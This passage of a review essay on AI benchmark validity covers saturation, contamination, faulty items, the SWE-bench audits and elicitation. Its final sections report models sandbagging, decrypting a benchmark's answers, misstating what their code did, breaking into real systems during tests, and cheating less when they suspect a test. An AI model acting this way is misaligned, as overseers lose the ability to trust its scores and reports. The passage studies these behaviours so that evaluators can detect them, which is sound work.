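- Measure only that phenomenon, by testing skills such as formatting on their own.
- Choose items that represent the whole range of possible tasks.
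- If reusing a dataset, report its weaknesses and compare results on the old and new versions.
- Prepare for contamination by checking for it and keeping some items private.
- Report uncertainty and use statistical tests to compare models.
- Study the errors to see whether they come from the phenomenon or from something else.
- Justify the test's validity, from the definition through to the final claim.

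They worked through GSM8K as an example and concluded that it is generally valid as a test of school mathematics, and that anyone using it to discuss logical reasoning should explain the connection. GSM8K's makers wrote the problems from scratch, had people check them, and reported variation over repeated runs. They did not analyse errors or hold back a private set of items, and models later did markedly worse on fresh problems of the same kind, probably because some had trained on the originals.

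The review is good evidence of what benchmark papers report. It omits benchmarks that companies released without peer review, and a single expert coded most of the papers. When two experts coded the same paper, their agreement averaged 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, so the percentages are approximate. The review also did not test whether benchmarks that follow the advice predict performance better than those that don't.

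### Definitions of general capability

Reasoning is only one ability among several, but many evaluators want to measure general capability, which Raji and colleagues argue no finite benchmark can represent. One of their examples is GLUE, a set of language tasks presented as an evaluation of general language understanding. Its makers asked colleagues for ideas, received 30, and discarded some because of licensing problems or awkward formats. Raji and colleagues would expect the makers of a real test of general ability to choose tasks systematically or from a theory of the abilities involved. They don't think adding tasks to a collection like GLUE would help. They recommend benchmarks for specific, well-defined jobs, and audits and error analysis for broader questions.

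Hendrycks and colleagues take their theory from human psychology. They define artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. To make this testable they use the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists built from a century of statistical work on which mental tests people tend to do well or badly on together. It has general intelligence at the top, broad abilities below it, and dozens of narrow ones at the bottom. Hendrycks and colleagues derive ten abilities from it and give each a tenth of the total. These were their scores for two older OpenAI models:

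| Ability (10 points each) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

Their definition partly answers Raji and colleagues because it specifies tasks and lets evaluators use the best tests available at the time, so no fixed dataset has to represent an ability. The drawback is that different graders can arrive at different totals.

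Because the total is an average, it can hide a serious weakness in one ability. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that a system could score 90% and still be badly impaired by "amnesia", an inability to store any new long-term memories, so they recommend reporting the whole profile of scores. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) compares other ways of averaging the ten abilities that penalise such gaps. The geometric mean, which multiplies the ten scores together and takes the tenth root, penalises them severely and would give GPT-5 a total of zero because it scores zero on at least one ability.

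The weights are also a choice. Hendrycks and colleagues leave out physical abilities such as touch and movement. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) draws on the same theory but gives sensory and motor abilities half the score, so a system with no body would get 50% even if it had full marks on everything else. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) credits the human theory with one safeguard: its list of abilities predates the dispute about AI, so nobody could have drawn it up to suit a particular system. That safeguard does not cover the adapted tests or the weights.

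DeepMind's framework also has ten parts, called faculties. Eight are basic: perception, generation (producing text, speech or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (knowing and monitoring one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of these.

The main advance in Burnell and colleagues' proposal is the human comparison. They propose giving the tasks used to test an AI system, with the same instructions and tools, to a representative sample of adults who have at least finished secondary school. An evaluator would then report what share of those people the system outperforms on each of ten faculties. A system below the human median on any faculty has a significant weakness, however well it does on the other nine, whereas in a total score its strengths could offset that weakness.

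The tasks would have to isolate one faculty each, stay private, vary in format and difficulty, and pass an independent audit. Existing tests fall well short of this. Burnell and colleagues find large gaps in test coverage of metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition, and many of the good tests for other faculties are public, so they may end up in training data. The framework is still a plan, and its example profiles are of hypothetical systems.

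### Generality without intelligence

In *On the Measure of a Model*, Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025) argue that evaluators should stop trying to measure intelligence. They identify three assumptions behind such efforts: that systems should do well on a wide range of tasks (generality), that some fixed set of tasks represents capability (stability), and that intelligence is a real trait that explains success (realism). They keep only generality.

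Their case against realism is that scores on different tasks could rise and fall together simply because the tasks place overlapping demands on a system. If so, a single underlying trait adds nothing to the explanation. They also show that models rank differently on ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles often described as a test of intelligence, than on LMArena, where people vote for the answers they prefer. This is weaker evidence, since people may prefer an answer for its style.

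To show that generality can stand alone, they imagine three engineers who each build a robot for handball, badminton and polo. The first trains the robot on all three sports and succeeds. The second trains it only on handball and badminton, and it fails at polo. The third looks for a general "athletic intelligence", but no such quality fits the conflicting demands of the three sports. The story illustrates their position but doesn't prove it, because they chose how each robot would perform.

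Dhar and colleagues first define generality as average performance over a range of tasks, then argue that an average hides too much. They therefore use the success rate $\psi(h)$ at each level of difficulty $h$, and measure generality as

$$\Gamma = \frac{1}{S}, \qquad S^2 = \int_0^\infty (h-\bar{h})^2\,\psi(h)\,dh$$

where $\bar{h}$ is the average difficulty, weighted by the success rate. $S$ is small when a system succeeds on nearly all the easier tasks and then fails cleanly beyond some point, and large when its successes are scattered.

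This captures something useful, since a system with a clean limit is easier to predict. But $\Gamma$ can't serve as a measure of capability. A system that solves everything up to difficulty 10 and nothing harder has a $\Gamma$ of about 0.11. A weaker system that stops at difficulty 5 has a $\Gamma$ of about 0.31, so it counts as nearly three times as general. Evaluators would have to report $\Gamma$ together with the difficulty that the system can reach. They would also need a sound scale of difficulty and a representative range of tasks, both of which are hard to get for a general-purpose system.

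The argument is persuasive as a warning against reading too much into the word "intelligence", but less persuasive as an objection to using a general factor to make predictions. If models that do well on some tests reliably do well on others, a forecaster can use that pattern whatever causes it, though without knowing the cause, they will find it hard to tell when the pattern will stop holding.

### Do human categories fit machines?

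Psychologists derived the human list of abilities from differences between people. The same abilities may not go together in a machine with a different design and training. Unlike people, language models take in text without seeing it, and some AI systems perceive by laser or generate images directly. A test may also measure something different in a machine. Examiners have no reason to ask a student the same question in several phrasings, but small changes in wording can alter a model's answer. Nguyen considers it an open question whether understanding has to be human-like.

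A system's memory score can depend heavily on how memory is defined. Hendrycks and colleagues gave GPT-5 a score of zero for long-term memory storage. Developers work around this gap by having models keep large amounts of text in view or look things up. Hendrycks and colleagues regard this as a "contortion" that hides a real weakness and won't scale to work lasting weeks. Someone less attached to human categories might see it as a different way of remembering. DeepMind's framework does not use the human split between short-term and long-term memory and covers only how well a system keeps track of information over time.

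Burnell and colleagues concede much of the objection. They expect that some human faculties will not matter for machines and that machines will develop others, and they present their list as a starting point for revision. They mainly reply that the framework concerns what a system can do, whatever mechanism it uses. Hendrycks and colleagues add that humans are the only existing example of general intelligence. Both replies work well if the question is whether AI can match people, but they are less convincing if it is how to describe an AI system in the way that best predicts its behaviour.

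Researchers can test the second question by looking for abilities that vary together across models, as psychologists did with people. The human theory treats reasoning and knowledge as separate broad abilities, but Desai and colleagues could not separate them in 53 models. This supports the objection, but only modestly while the general factor remains in the data. Researchers also have little evidence so far of what a low score on one faculty means in practice. For example, Burnell and colleagues expect a system that cannot plan to struggle with long tasks, but say that researchers still have to demonstrate such links. They advise anyone deploying a system to test it on the actual work as well.

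## Choosing tasks that still separate the best systems

A test can measure the right ability and still fail to show which of two systems has more of it if both get nearly everything right. Tests also become unreliable when models have seen the answers in training or when the answer key contains errors. Some of these problems raise scores and others lower them, so an average score alone won't show which are present.

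### Saturation, contamination and faulty items

A benchmark is saturated when the best systems score so close to its ceiling that it no longer separates them. A sign of saturation is that the leading scores differ by less than their margins of error. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) lists top-five scores from 98.2% to 99.2% on MATH-500, a selection of 500 problems from the MATH benchmark. The lowest of those scores corresponds to nine wrong answers and the highest to four.

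Contamination, the presence of test items or close copies in a system's training data, tends to raise scores. Signs of it can include a model doing better on exposed items than on fresh ones of the same kind, or reciting details of an item that were missing from the prompt. In *BenchMarker*, Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues (2026) searched the web for items from 12 multiple-choice benchmarks. On MMLU, ten models averaged 85% on the items found online and 75% on the rest. Memory may not explain the whole gap, since questions posted as study aids could also be easier. When the researchers removed the exposed items from all 12 benchmarks, the ranking of the ten models stayed the same, which fits Hardt's view that rankings hold up under considerable misuse of benchmarks.

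Faulty items include questions with a wrong answer key, two correct options or no clear meaning. They usually lower scores, and they can hold even a perfect system below 100%. Balepur and colleagues checked each item against 19 rules that educators use for writing exam questions. The models averaged 75% on items that broke two or more rules and 83% on the others, and removing the badly written items changed some models' rankings by up to two places. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) reports that mistakes in GSM8K and MMLU-Pro reappear in later benchmarks that reuse their items.

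Statistics can help find faulty test items without anyone rereading thousands of questions. If one ability explains most of the results on a test, better models should tend to do better on each item, so an item that breaks this pattern is worth checking. Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks*, flagged items this way on nine benchmarks, and expert reviewers confirmed that up to 84% of them were faulty. Experts still need to review the flagged items because an item can also break the pattern by testing a different ability.

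### Sixty benchmarks

Akhtar and colleagues studied which benchmarks saturate and why. They selected 60 text-only benchmarks, drawn mainly from 61 reports by major AI developers, and compared the top five scores on each. They call a benchmark stagnated if its leading models are statistically indistinguishable, and saturated if the leading scores are also close to the ceiling. A stagnated benchmark may become useful again when a new kind of model pulls ahead.

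Akhtar and colleagues found high or very high saturation in 29 of the 60 benchmarks. But their index does not separate saturation from stagnation, because it treats the best score so far as the ceiling. LiveBench, a regularly updated benchmark, gets 0.99 out of 1 on the index even though its leading models score only about 79%. Akhtar and colleagues themselves describe this case as stagnation. The leading models therefore have similar scores on each of the 29 benchmarks, but some of the tasks may be far from solved.

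They also tested six hypotheses:

| Hypothesis | Result |
|---|---|
| Public benchmarks saturate faster than private ones | No meaningful difference (56 public, 4 private) |
| English-only benchmarks saturate faster than multilingual ones | Higher rate, but the English-only ones are 16 months older on average |
| Human-written benchmarks resist saturation better than synthetic ones | Expert-made ones do better at similar ages; synthetic ones are too new to judge |
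| Multiple-choice and similar formats saturate faster than open-ended ones | No meaningful difference |
| Older and more popular benchmarks saturate faster | Weak trend with age; none with popularity once age is taken into account |
| Benchmarks built from templates saturate faster | No significant difference |

The trend with age is weaker than the paper's summary implies. Among benchmarks up to two years old, 42.9% were saturated, compared with 54.5% of those over five years old, and the difference was not statistically significant. Age and test size had the most consistent effects when the researchers analysed all the factors together. Larger tests were less saturated, but part of that result comes from the saturation formula, which includes the number of items. The finding on expert curation is more useful to a benchmark designer. Expert-curated benchmarks such as ARC-AGI and BIG-Bench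 Hard still separate the leading models after years of use, though an observational comparison can't prove that expert curation is the reason.

Akhtar and colleagues conclude that private test sets do not prevent saturation, but only four of their 60 benchmarks had private test sets, which is far too few to support that conclusion. Even if none of the four had been saturated, the result would have missed the usual 5% standard, because four benchmarks picked at random from the 60 would have about a 6% chance of all being unsaturated. The study therefore leaves open whether secrecy slows saturation. Secrecy is also meant to keep scores trustworthy while a test remains useful.

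### How the index behaves

The index compares the gap between the first and fifth scores, $s_1$ and $s_5$, with the standard error of that gap:

$$SE_\Delta = \sqrt{\frac{s_1(1-s_1)+s_5(1-s_5)}{n_{\text{eff}}}}, \qquad S = \exp\!\left[-\left(\frac{s_1-s_5}{SE_\Delta}\right)^2\right]$$

$S$ is close to 1 when the gap is small relative to the error. Akhtar and colleagues call 0.7 to 0.9 "high" saturation and 0.01 to 0.3 "low". Unusually, the effective number of items, $n_{\text{eff}}$, is by default the square root of the actual number, because benchmarks range from a few dozen items to several hundred thousand and the largest would otherwise look unsaturated just because of their size.

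Take a benchmark of 400 items on which the best model scores 92% and the fifth-best 88%. The effective size is 20 by default, and the alternative is to use all 400 items:

| | Effective size 20 | Effective size 400 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard error of the gap | 0.095 | 0.021 |
| Gap in standard errors | 0.42 | 1.89 |
| Index | 0.84 | 0.03 |
| Label | High | Low |

The same scores thus yield opposite labels. The "low" label is misleading, since the gap falls just short of the 1.96 standard errors needed for significance at the 95% level. The default can mislead in the other direction. If the fifth model had scored 87%, the gap would have been significant with all 400 items counted, but the default index would still have been 0.77, or "high".

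The labels, then, do not indicate whether a test can separate its leading models. Akhtar and colleagues' own checks support this. When they counted every item, the order of the 60 benchmarks from least to most saturated hardly changed (a rank correlation of 0.92), but only 18.3% of the benchmarks kept their label. Counting every item can only lower the index, so the total of 29 would also have fallen. The index is reasonable for ranking benchmarks by how close their leading models' scores are, but it is a poor way to count how many benchmarks can no longer separate those models.

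An evaluator with item-level results can do better than either version, because the formula treats the two models' scores as if they came from separate tests. In the example, the best model missed 32 items and the fifth missed 48. If the fifth missed the same 32 and 16 others, the best model was right on all 16 items where they differed, which would be very unlikely by chance.

### The decline of SWE-bench Verified

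SWE-bench, a benchmark from 2023, consists of 2,294 real issues, mostly bug reports, from 12 open-source Python projects. A model receives an issue and the code from before a human developer fixed the problem, and must write its own fix. Hidden tests check that the problem is gone and that everything else still works.

Some of those tests rejected correct fixes, and some issues were too vague to act on. OpenAI therefore had software developers review 1,699 of the problems, with three developers per problem, and kept 500. It released them in August 2024 as SWE-bench Verified, and scores on it became standard in announcements of new models. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* reports that 93 developers took part in the review and estimates that 5–10% of the items still have errors.

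By early 2026 progress had slowed, with the best score rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. On 23 February, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) announced that the company would stop reporting the score and urged other developers to do the same. It had audited the 138 problems that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts, with at least six engineers reviewing each. They found serious flaws in 59.4% of them:

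- In 35.5%, the tests demanded details that the issue never mentioned. One test imported a function called `get_annotation`, so a correct fix that used any other name failed.
- In 18.8%, the tests checked for extra features. One problem described a single bug, but its tests came from a code change that had fixed three.
- The other 5.1% had miscellaneous faults.

The 82 flawed problems make up 16.4% of the benchmark. If no system could pass them fairly, the highest fair score would be 83.6%, less than three points above the record. Yet GPT-5.2 had solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required a parameter called `edit_only` that the issue did not ask for, and the model's written reasoning shows that it had learned the parameter from the project's later release notes. Near the top of the scale, a higher score could therefore come from having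 memorized more of the projects' history.

To see how far the exposure went, OpenAI had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about each problem for up to 15 turns. For some tasks, each model could reproduce the original human fix or exact wording from the problem. This shows that the models had seen some of the material, but not how much it helped them.

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, estimated the effect by disguising the projects. They reworded the issues, renamed files and functions, reordered the code and rewrote parts of it, without changing what the program did. A class called QuerySet might become LedgerSuite. Scores on SWE-bench Verified fell by 6.0 to 11.2 points for three models. A fourth model's score fell by 14.4 points, but they tested it only on the 300 problems with the strongest signs of leakage. Renaming caused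 most of the decline.

To test whether the disguise simply makes code harder to read, Chen and colleagues tried it on 110 problems from after the release of one of the models, GPT-5.4-mini, which solved 17.27% of them with or without the disguise. This is weak evidence, because the same model had lost about a quarter of its successes on SWE-bench Verified, and a proportional loss here would have been only four points, within the margin of error of about seven. The number of steps the model took is better evidence, since the disguise raised it by 76% on the old problems and by 8% on the new ones. Even so, a model can be familiar with a project without knowing the answer to a problem. A firm that builds websites with Django, one of the 12 projects, might benefit from a model that knows Django well, but a firm with its own private code would get worse results than the score suggests.

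Some developers kept using the benchmark with precautions. *SWE Atlas* (2026) notes that when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7, it screened SWE-bench problems for signs of memorisation and excluded the flagged ones from its headline scores. This removes some of the inflation, but companies that flag different problems are no longer reporting results on the same test.

### Harder tasks and unsolved problems

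Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *The Benchmark Ceiling*, offer a simple model of why benchmarks wear out. The power of an item to separate the best systems is

$$d = \phi(\theta - c)\,(1 - z)$$

where $\theta$ is the item's difficulty, $c$ is the capability of the leading systems, and $z$ runs from 0 to 1 as the item becomes more exposed. The function $\phi$ peaks where difficulty equals capability, as the slope of the logistic curve does. As $c$ rises, the easy items stop contributing and the useful information comes from a shrinking group of hard ones. (The model has no term for a wrong answer key, which would ruin an item of any difficulty.)

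The natural remedy is to write harder items, but few people can write questions that defeat the best systems. Esposito and Zhang argue that private benchmark makers will spend too little because most of the benefit goes to others, and they want public money to make up the difference. Their model assumes that the cost of an item rises faster and faster with its difficulty, and practitioners describe something similar. In Epoch AI's *Are AI benchmarks doomed?*, a podcast with the people who build its benchmarks, the host describes projects that cost millions of dollars and last a year or two. GPQA, a graduate-level science test released in late 2023, needed several experts to review each question and lasted about two years.

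Reasoning tests used to consist of text-only tasks that had easily graded answers and that an expert could finish in hours. Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) considers this design obsolete and recommends dropping at least one of those features. One option is to include images, which models still struggle with. When Epoch's staff laid out the parts of some IKEA furniture and asked models which step of the manual first used each part, the best model got about 40% right. Another option is to use tasks with no short correct answer, though someone then has to judge the results. Epoch suggests using judges who already do such work, as in 2025, when the official markers of the International Mathematical Olympiad graded AI solutions.

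Longer tasks are a third option, but they also eventually stop separating the best systems. By August 2026, Epoch AI's *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* (2026) described METR's time-horizon measure as saturated. Tom Adamczewski, an engineer at Epoch, tried to leave more room for improvement with MirrorCode, a benchmark in which a model has to rebuild an existing program from its documentation and a working copy, without seeing the source code. The designer can raise the difficulty by choosing a bigger program. Models still mastered many of the early tasks before the benchmark was released. One was rebuilding a 16,000-line program, which Adamczewski guesses would take an engineer several weeks. His colleague Greg Burnham recommends testing current models on a few sample tasks before spending months on a full set.

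Benchmarks made of unsolved problems can measure abilities beyond what humans have already achieved. Epoch's FrontierMath: Open Problems consists of mathematical problems that people have tried and failed to solve, each with a program that can check a proposed solution. The answers can't leak because nobody has found them yet, and a success is worth studying for its own sake. Suitable problems are hard to find because they have to be interesting, unsolved and checkable by computer, and AI has been little help in thinking of them. They are also a poor way to compare systems, since every system scores zero on a problem until one of them solves it.

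### Secret, renewed and repaired items

Keeping items secret, or replacing them regularly, deals with contamination more directly. Esposito and Zhang favour a protected pool of items that changes over time, with published procedures and independent oversight. However, outsiders can't look for mistakes in questions they can't see. OpenAI could find the faults in SWE-bench Verified only because it had the problems and the tests.

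Renewing a benchmark takes work for as long as it is in use, and each batch of new items may be small, like the 110 new problems in Chen and colleagues' check. New items also complicate comparisons with old scores and don't necessarily separate the leaders any better, as LiveBench shows. Disguising old items takes less work than writing new ones, but the models in Chen and colleagues' tests took many more steps on the disguised items, which makes each run more expensive.

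Repair keeps the original questions and corrects the mistakes. *HLE-Verified* (2026) applied it to Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 very difficult questions. Only 668 passed review unchanged. The reviewers corrected another 1,143 and marked the other 689 as uncertain. Models' scores rose by 7 to 10 points overall, and by 30 to 40 points on the questions that had contained errors. Repair therefore brings the benchmark closer to saturation, but further gains are more likely to reflect real improvements in ability.

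Using a language model to revise a benchmark can also introduce new faults. MMLU-Pro made MMLU harder by having a model write extra wrong options, but some of them were correct. For example, one question asks how much an element's atomic number changes, and the options include both "zero", the intended answer, and "does not change". Balepur and colleagues estimate that the share of items with more than one correct answer rose from 10% to 22%. They also asked three models to fix the badly written items in TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions. The share that broke at least two question-writing rules fell from 97% to between 64% and 68%, but more than half the items gained a new error.

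SWE-bench Pro shows how quickly a replacement can fail. OpenAI recommended it in February 2026 as the successor to SWE-bench Verified. Within eight months, the best score on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3%. In July, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* withdrew the recommendation after another audit. An automated filter had flagged 286 tasks. AI agents working with a researcher judged 200 of them broken, and a separate team of engineers, five to a task, judged 249 broken, so OpenAI put the share at about 30%. If that is right, the system that scored 80.3% must have passed at least a third of the broken tasks. Some had tests so lax that an incomplete fix could pass. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the research firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark because some models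 copied solutions from the projects' recorded histories. That leak is easy to close, and Epoch deletes the later history before it runs SWE-bench Verified.

Both SWE-bench audits found the same underlying problem. Developers wrote the tests to check one particular change to their own project, not to judge every possible solution. OpenAI now wants experienced programmers to write tasks specifically for evaluation. That costs more than collecting them from GitHub, but using AI agents to inspect each task has made mistakes cheaper to find.

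### When a saturated test is good news

A benchmark may also saturate because the systems have learned to do the task. Akhtar and colleagues accept this and call saturation neutral in itself. Burnham goes further and writes that "a saturated benchmark is not a problem". He argues that even a test that models master on the day of its release is useful, because it replaces a vague impression of progress with a definite result.

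He is right if the test is valid and the conclusion is limited to the kinds of tasks it contains. SWE-bench Verified would have been a poor basis for even a narrow conclusion, because its scores depended so much on faulty tests and code the models had memorized.

How much saturation matters also depends on what the result is for. A test of whether a system can do a dangerous task at all does not need to rank the systems that can. But small differences near the ceiling may matter most to someone choosing a system to run unattended. On MATH-500, the fifth-best model's error rate is 1.8% and the leader's is 0.8%, a difference that would produce 10,000 extra mistakes over a million similar problems. The benchmark is too small to show whether the difference is real. About 1,000 items would be enough if the gap stayed the same size, but they would have to be nearly free of faults, since wrong answer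 keys in 1% of them would produce more apparent errors than the best model makes.

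## Getting a result that reflects what the system can do

Even a flawless test can misrepresent a system, because the score also depends on the conditions of the run. For a multiple-choice question, those conditions are little more than the wording of the prompt. An agent, a model that works through a task on its own with tools, may take a hundred steps, and each step depends on what the tools return and how much computing the evaluator allows. If every step has to succeed and each does so 99% of the time, the agent finishes 37% of hundred-step tasks. A clearer error message that raised the rate per step to 99.5% would increase that to 61%. This arithmetic exaggerates the effect, because agents can notice mistakes and go back, but *Beyond the Leaderboard* (Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais, 2026), a review of 27 papers on how agents fail, also found that failures compound as tasks get longer.

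Elicitation means finding the conditions under which a system performs best. An evaluator can adjust the prompt, the tools and scaffold, the computing budget, the number of attempts and, with enough access, the model's training.

### The conditions of a run

Customers who write "cancel my subscription" and "end my plan" want the same thing, but an agent may help only one of them. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave 15 models five rewordings of each task and found that some models were much more sensitive to wording than others. Most of the models coped well when the researchers made tools fail at random, so rewording a task could hurt their performance more than tool failures did. An evaluator should therefore try several prompts and choose between them using practice items, because choosing the prompt that scores best on the test itself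 would inflate the result.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 shows the effect of the scaffold. On BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure information on the web, the model scored 83.73% as a single agent and 86.57% when several agents worked together. With 1,266 questions, that is 36 more correct answers and about a sixth fewer errors. The gap is only about twice its standard error by the simple formula, and the comparison does not isolate the scaffold because several agents probably used more computing than one.

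Scaffolds can matter far more than that. On TravelPlanner, where a model must plan a trip that meets many constraints at once, Albayaydh and colleagues report a success rate of 0.6% for GPT-4 and about 10% for later reasoning models. Adding outside software that checks the plans raised the best result to about 65%. The software did part of the job, so it's debatable how much of this capability is the model's. For a travel company that would use the model and checker together, 65% is the relevant figure, but someone comparing models needs to give them all the same checker.

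A bigger computing budget lets a model reason for longer or try several approaches and choose one. Bengio and colleagues attribute particularly large gains on complex problems in mathematics, software engineering and science to extra computing at the time of use. The results are less consistent with agents. Albayaydh and colleagues cite a study of ten agents in which neither longer reasoning nor trying more approaches reliably helped, and a leaderboard on which higher reasoning effort lowered accuracy in most runs. The ten-agent study's explanation is that longer reasoning stops helping once the model's working memory is full, and that extra approaches help only if the model can identify which of them worked. Evaluators therefore can't assume that the highest setting gives the best score, and have to test several budgets and report the score at each.

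More attempts always raise the chance of at least one success. If a system succeeds with probability $p$ on each independent try, the chance of at least one success in $k$ tries is

$$1-(1-p)^k$$

A system that solves a problem 5% of the time has a 96% chance of solving it at least once in 64 tries, which is how many OpenAI gave o3 in its audit of SWE-bench Verified. The 96% figure is a fair measure of the system if somebody can recognise the success. A mathematician with a program that checks proofs, for example, can easily discard 63 failures. The 5% figure is a fairer measure of an agent that issues refunds to customers, because it gets only one try.

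Extra training can reveal capabilities that prompting does not. In Zhang and colleagues' study, training models on practice questions changed their ranking. When testers use a differently trained version to check for dangerous capabilities, it is usually because a refusal looks like inability. Anthropic therefore tested versions of Opus 4.6 without its safeguards and harmlessness training, along with snapshots from several points in training, and based its assessment of dangerous capabilities on all their scores. This approach is sensible when missing a capability is worse than overestimating one. Reporting the top scores this way in an advertisement would be misleading, because they may come from different snapshots and the highest of several noisy results tends to be partly luck.

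### Scores that are too low

Many underestimates of a system's ability are accidental. A tool crashes, or the model runs out of budget one step from the end, and the run counts as an ordinary failure in the average. Reading the transcript, the full record of a run, usually reveals the cause. It also helps to vary the conditions. If doubling the budget raises the score a good deal, the original score reflected the budget limit as much as the model's ability.

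Outside evaluators often have little time for any of this. Before Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) had access to the model and its visible reasoning for ten business days and ran only a few tests. It relied mainly on information from Anthropic, which supplied scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with an employee. Anthropic could edit METR's draft summary, though METR approved the final text.

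A model might also do badly on purpose, for example because it inferred that a high score would lead to restrictions on its use. Researchers call this sandbagging. Repeating the test won't rule it out, because a model that held back once could do so again. Evaluators instead look for inconsistent results, such as a weak score on one dangerous task from a model that does well on all closely related tasks. They can also train the model briefly on the task, since a large improvement after very little practice suggests that it already had the ability. Transcripts are also useful if the model writes down what it is doing.

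None of these methods can prove that a model has no hidden abilities. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues that the company's models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, but lists as a limitation that these capabilities may be stronger than the company believes. For this reason, a failure on a dangerous task is weaker evidence about what a model can do than a success.

### Scores that are too high

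A score overstates ability when the evaluator allows more attempts than users will have, or when the system earns points without doing the task. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) reports an example of the second problem, in which the model recognised the BrowseComp benchmark in some runs and decrypted its answers. After improving its detection of unintended solutions, Anthropic found three more in the best single-agent result and 11 in the multi-agent one. It marked the three as wrong and reran the 11 with the leaks blocked, and the agents still solved eight of those. Both scores fell by only about a quarter of a point.

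A test with an easier shortcut could lose much more, and a quick look at the transcripts may not reveal that the model took it. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, the researcher peralice (2026) ran Claude Fable 5.2 on tasks that offer an opportunity to cheat. An automated grader flagged some runs, but peralice skimmed them and thought the grader was wrong, because the model's account of its work sounded honest. A closer look showed that the numbers in the model's code differed from the ones it claimed to have used, and that the difference mattered. Checking a transcript therefore requires comparing what the model reports with what it did.

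When there are many runs, people can't read every transcript. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which its models broke into real computer systems during tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had given them access. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three of the cases. It missed the fourth because it had overlooked a set of transcripts from runs with internet access. The company then ran a filter over about 481 million transcripts and had Claude review the 9.2 million flagged. This search found the same four cases and no others as serious. That is reassuring, although the search relied on Claude to judge the conduct of Claude models, much as in a benchmark where a model grades itself.

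Repeating runs is the best way to avoid missing occasional behaviour. In a test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), Claude Mythos 5 had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network, with internet access deliberately switched on. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the scope of the test in nine of 43 runs, in ways that affected real people and organisations. At that rate, a single run would have had a 79% chance of showing nothing wrong, and ten runs would still have had a chance of nearly 10%. Even 43 clean runs would have been compatible with a true rate of up to about 7%.

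### Evaluation awareness

A model may behave differently when it recognizes or suspects that it is being tested, which is called evaluation awareness. Bengio and colleagues warned in February 2026 that evaluation awareness was becoming more common and making tests before release less reliable. The simplest way to measure it is to count how often a model mentions in its written reasoning that it might be in a test. But a model may recognize a test without writing that down, so researchers also use interpretability tools, which try to read what a model represents internally.

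Anthropic used such tools on Claude Mythos 5.2. *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) describes it as the same underlying model as Fable 5.2, with different safeguards. An investigator with interpretability tools reviews each transcript from an automated audit of the model's behaviour. A judge then rates the evidence from 1 to 10, where 6 or more means that awareness of a test shaped a concrete choice. cheema (2026) reports in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that 43% of transcripts scored 6 or more for Mythos 5.2, compared with 36% for Claude Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

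The UK government's figure is much higher. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether it behaves as its developers intend. The two results don't conflict, because AISI counted how often the model considered the possibility, while Anthropic counted how often the model acted on it, and they used different scenarios.

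Neither percentage reveals how much the model's behaviour changed, or in which direction, and this is cheema's main complaint. A model that always knew it was in a test and always behaved as it would elsewhere would be perfectly safe to test. The danger is a difference between the two, and the size of that difference determines how misleading a test is. If a model recognises a share $a$ of tests, the rate of bad behaviour that an evaluator observes is

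$$r_{\text{observed}} = a\,r_{\text{aware}} + (1-a)\,r_{\text{unaware}}$$

Suppose a model recognises 90% of tests as tests, and misbehaves in 5% of the ones it recognises and 30% of the ones it doesn't. The evaluator will observe misbehaviour in 7.5% of all tests, a quarter of the rate to expect in similar situations that the model takes to be real.

A small experiment by peralice suggests that such differences can be large. On a task with an obvious way to cheat, adding a line to the prompt that identified the task as part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour cut Fable 5.2's rate of cheating from 34% to 7%. The same line lowered the rate for its predecessor, Fable 5.1, only from 57% to 53%. The experiment took a couple of days and used one artificial task, and peralice calls it tentative. Fable 5.2 might cheat more than 34% of the time when unobserved, because it may have suspected a test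 even without the added line.

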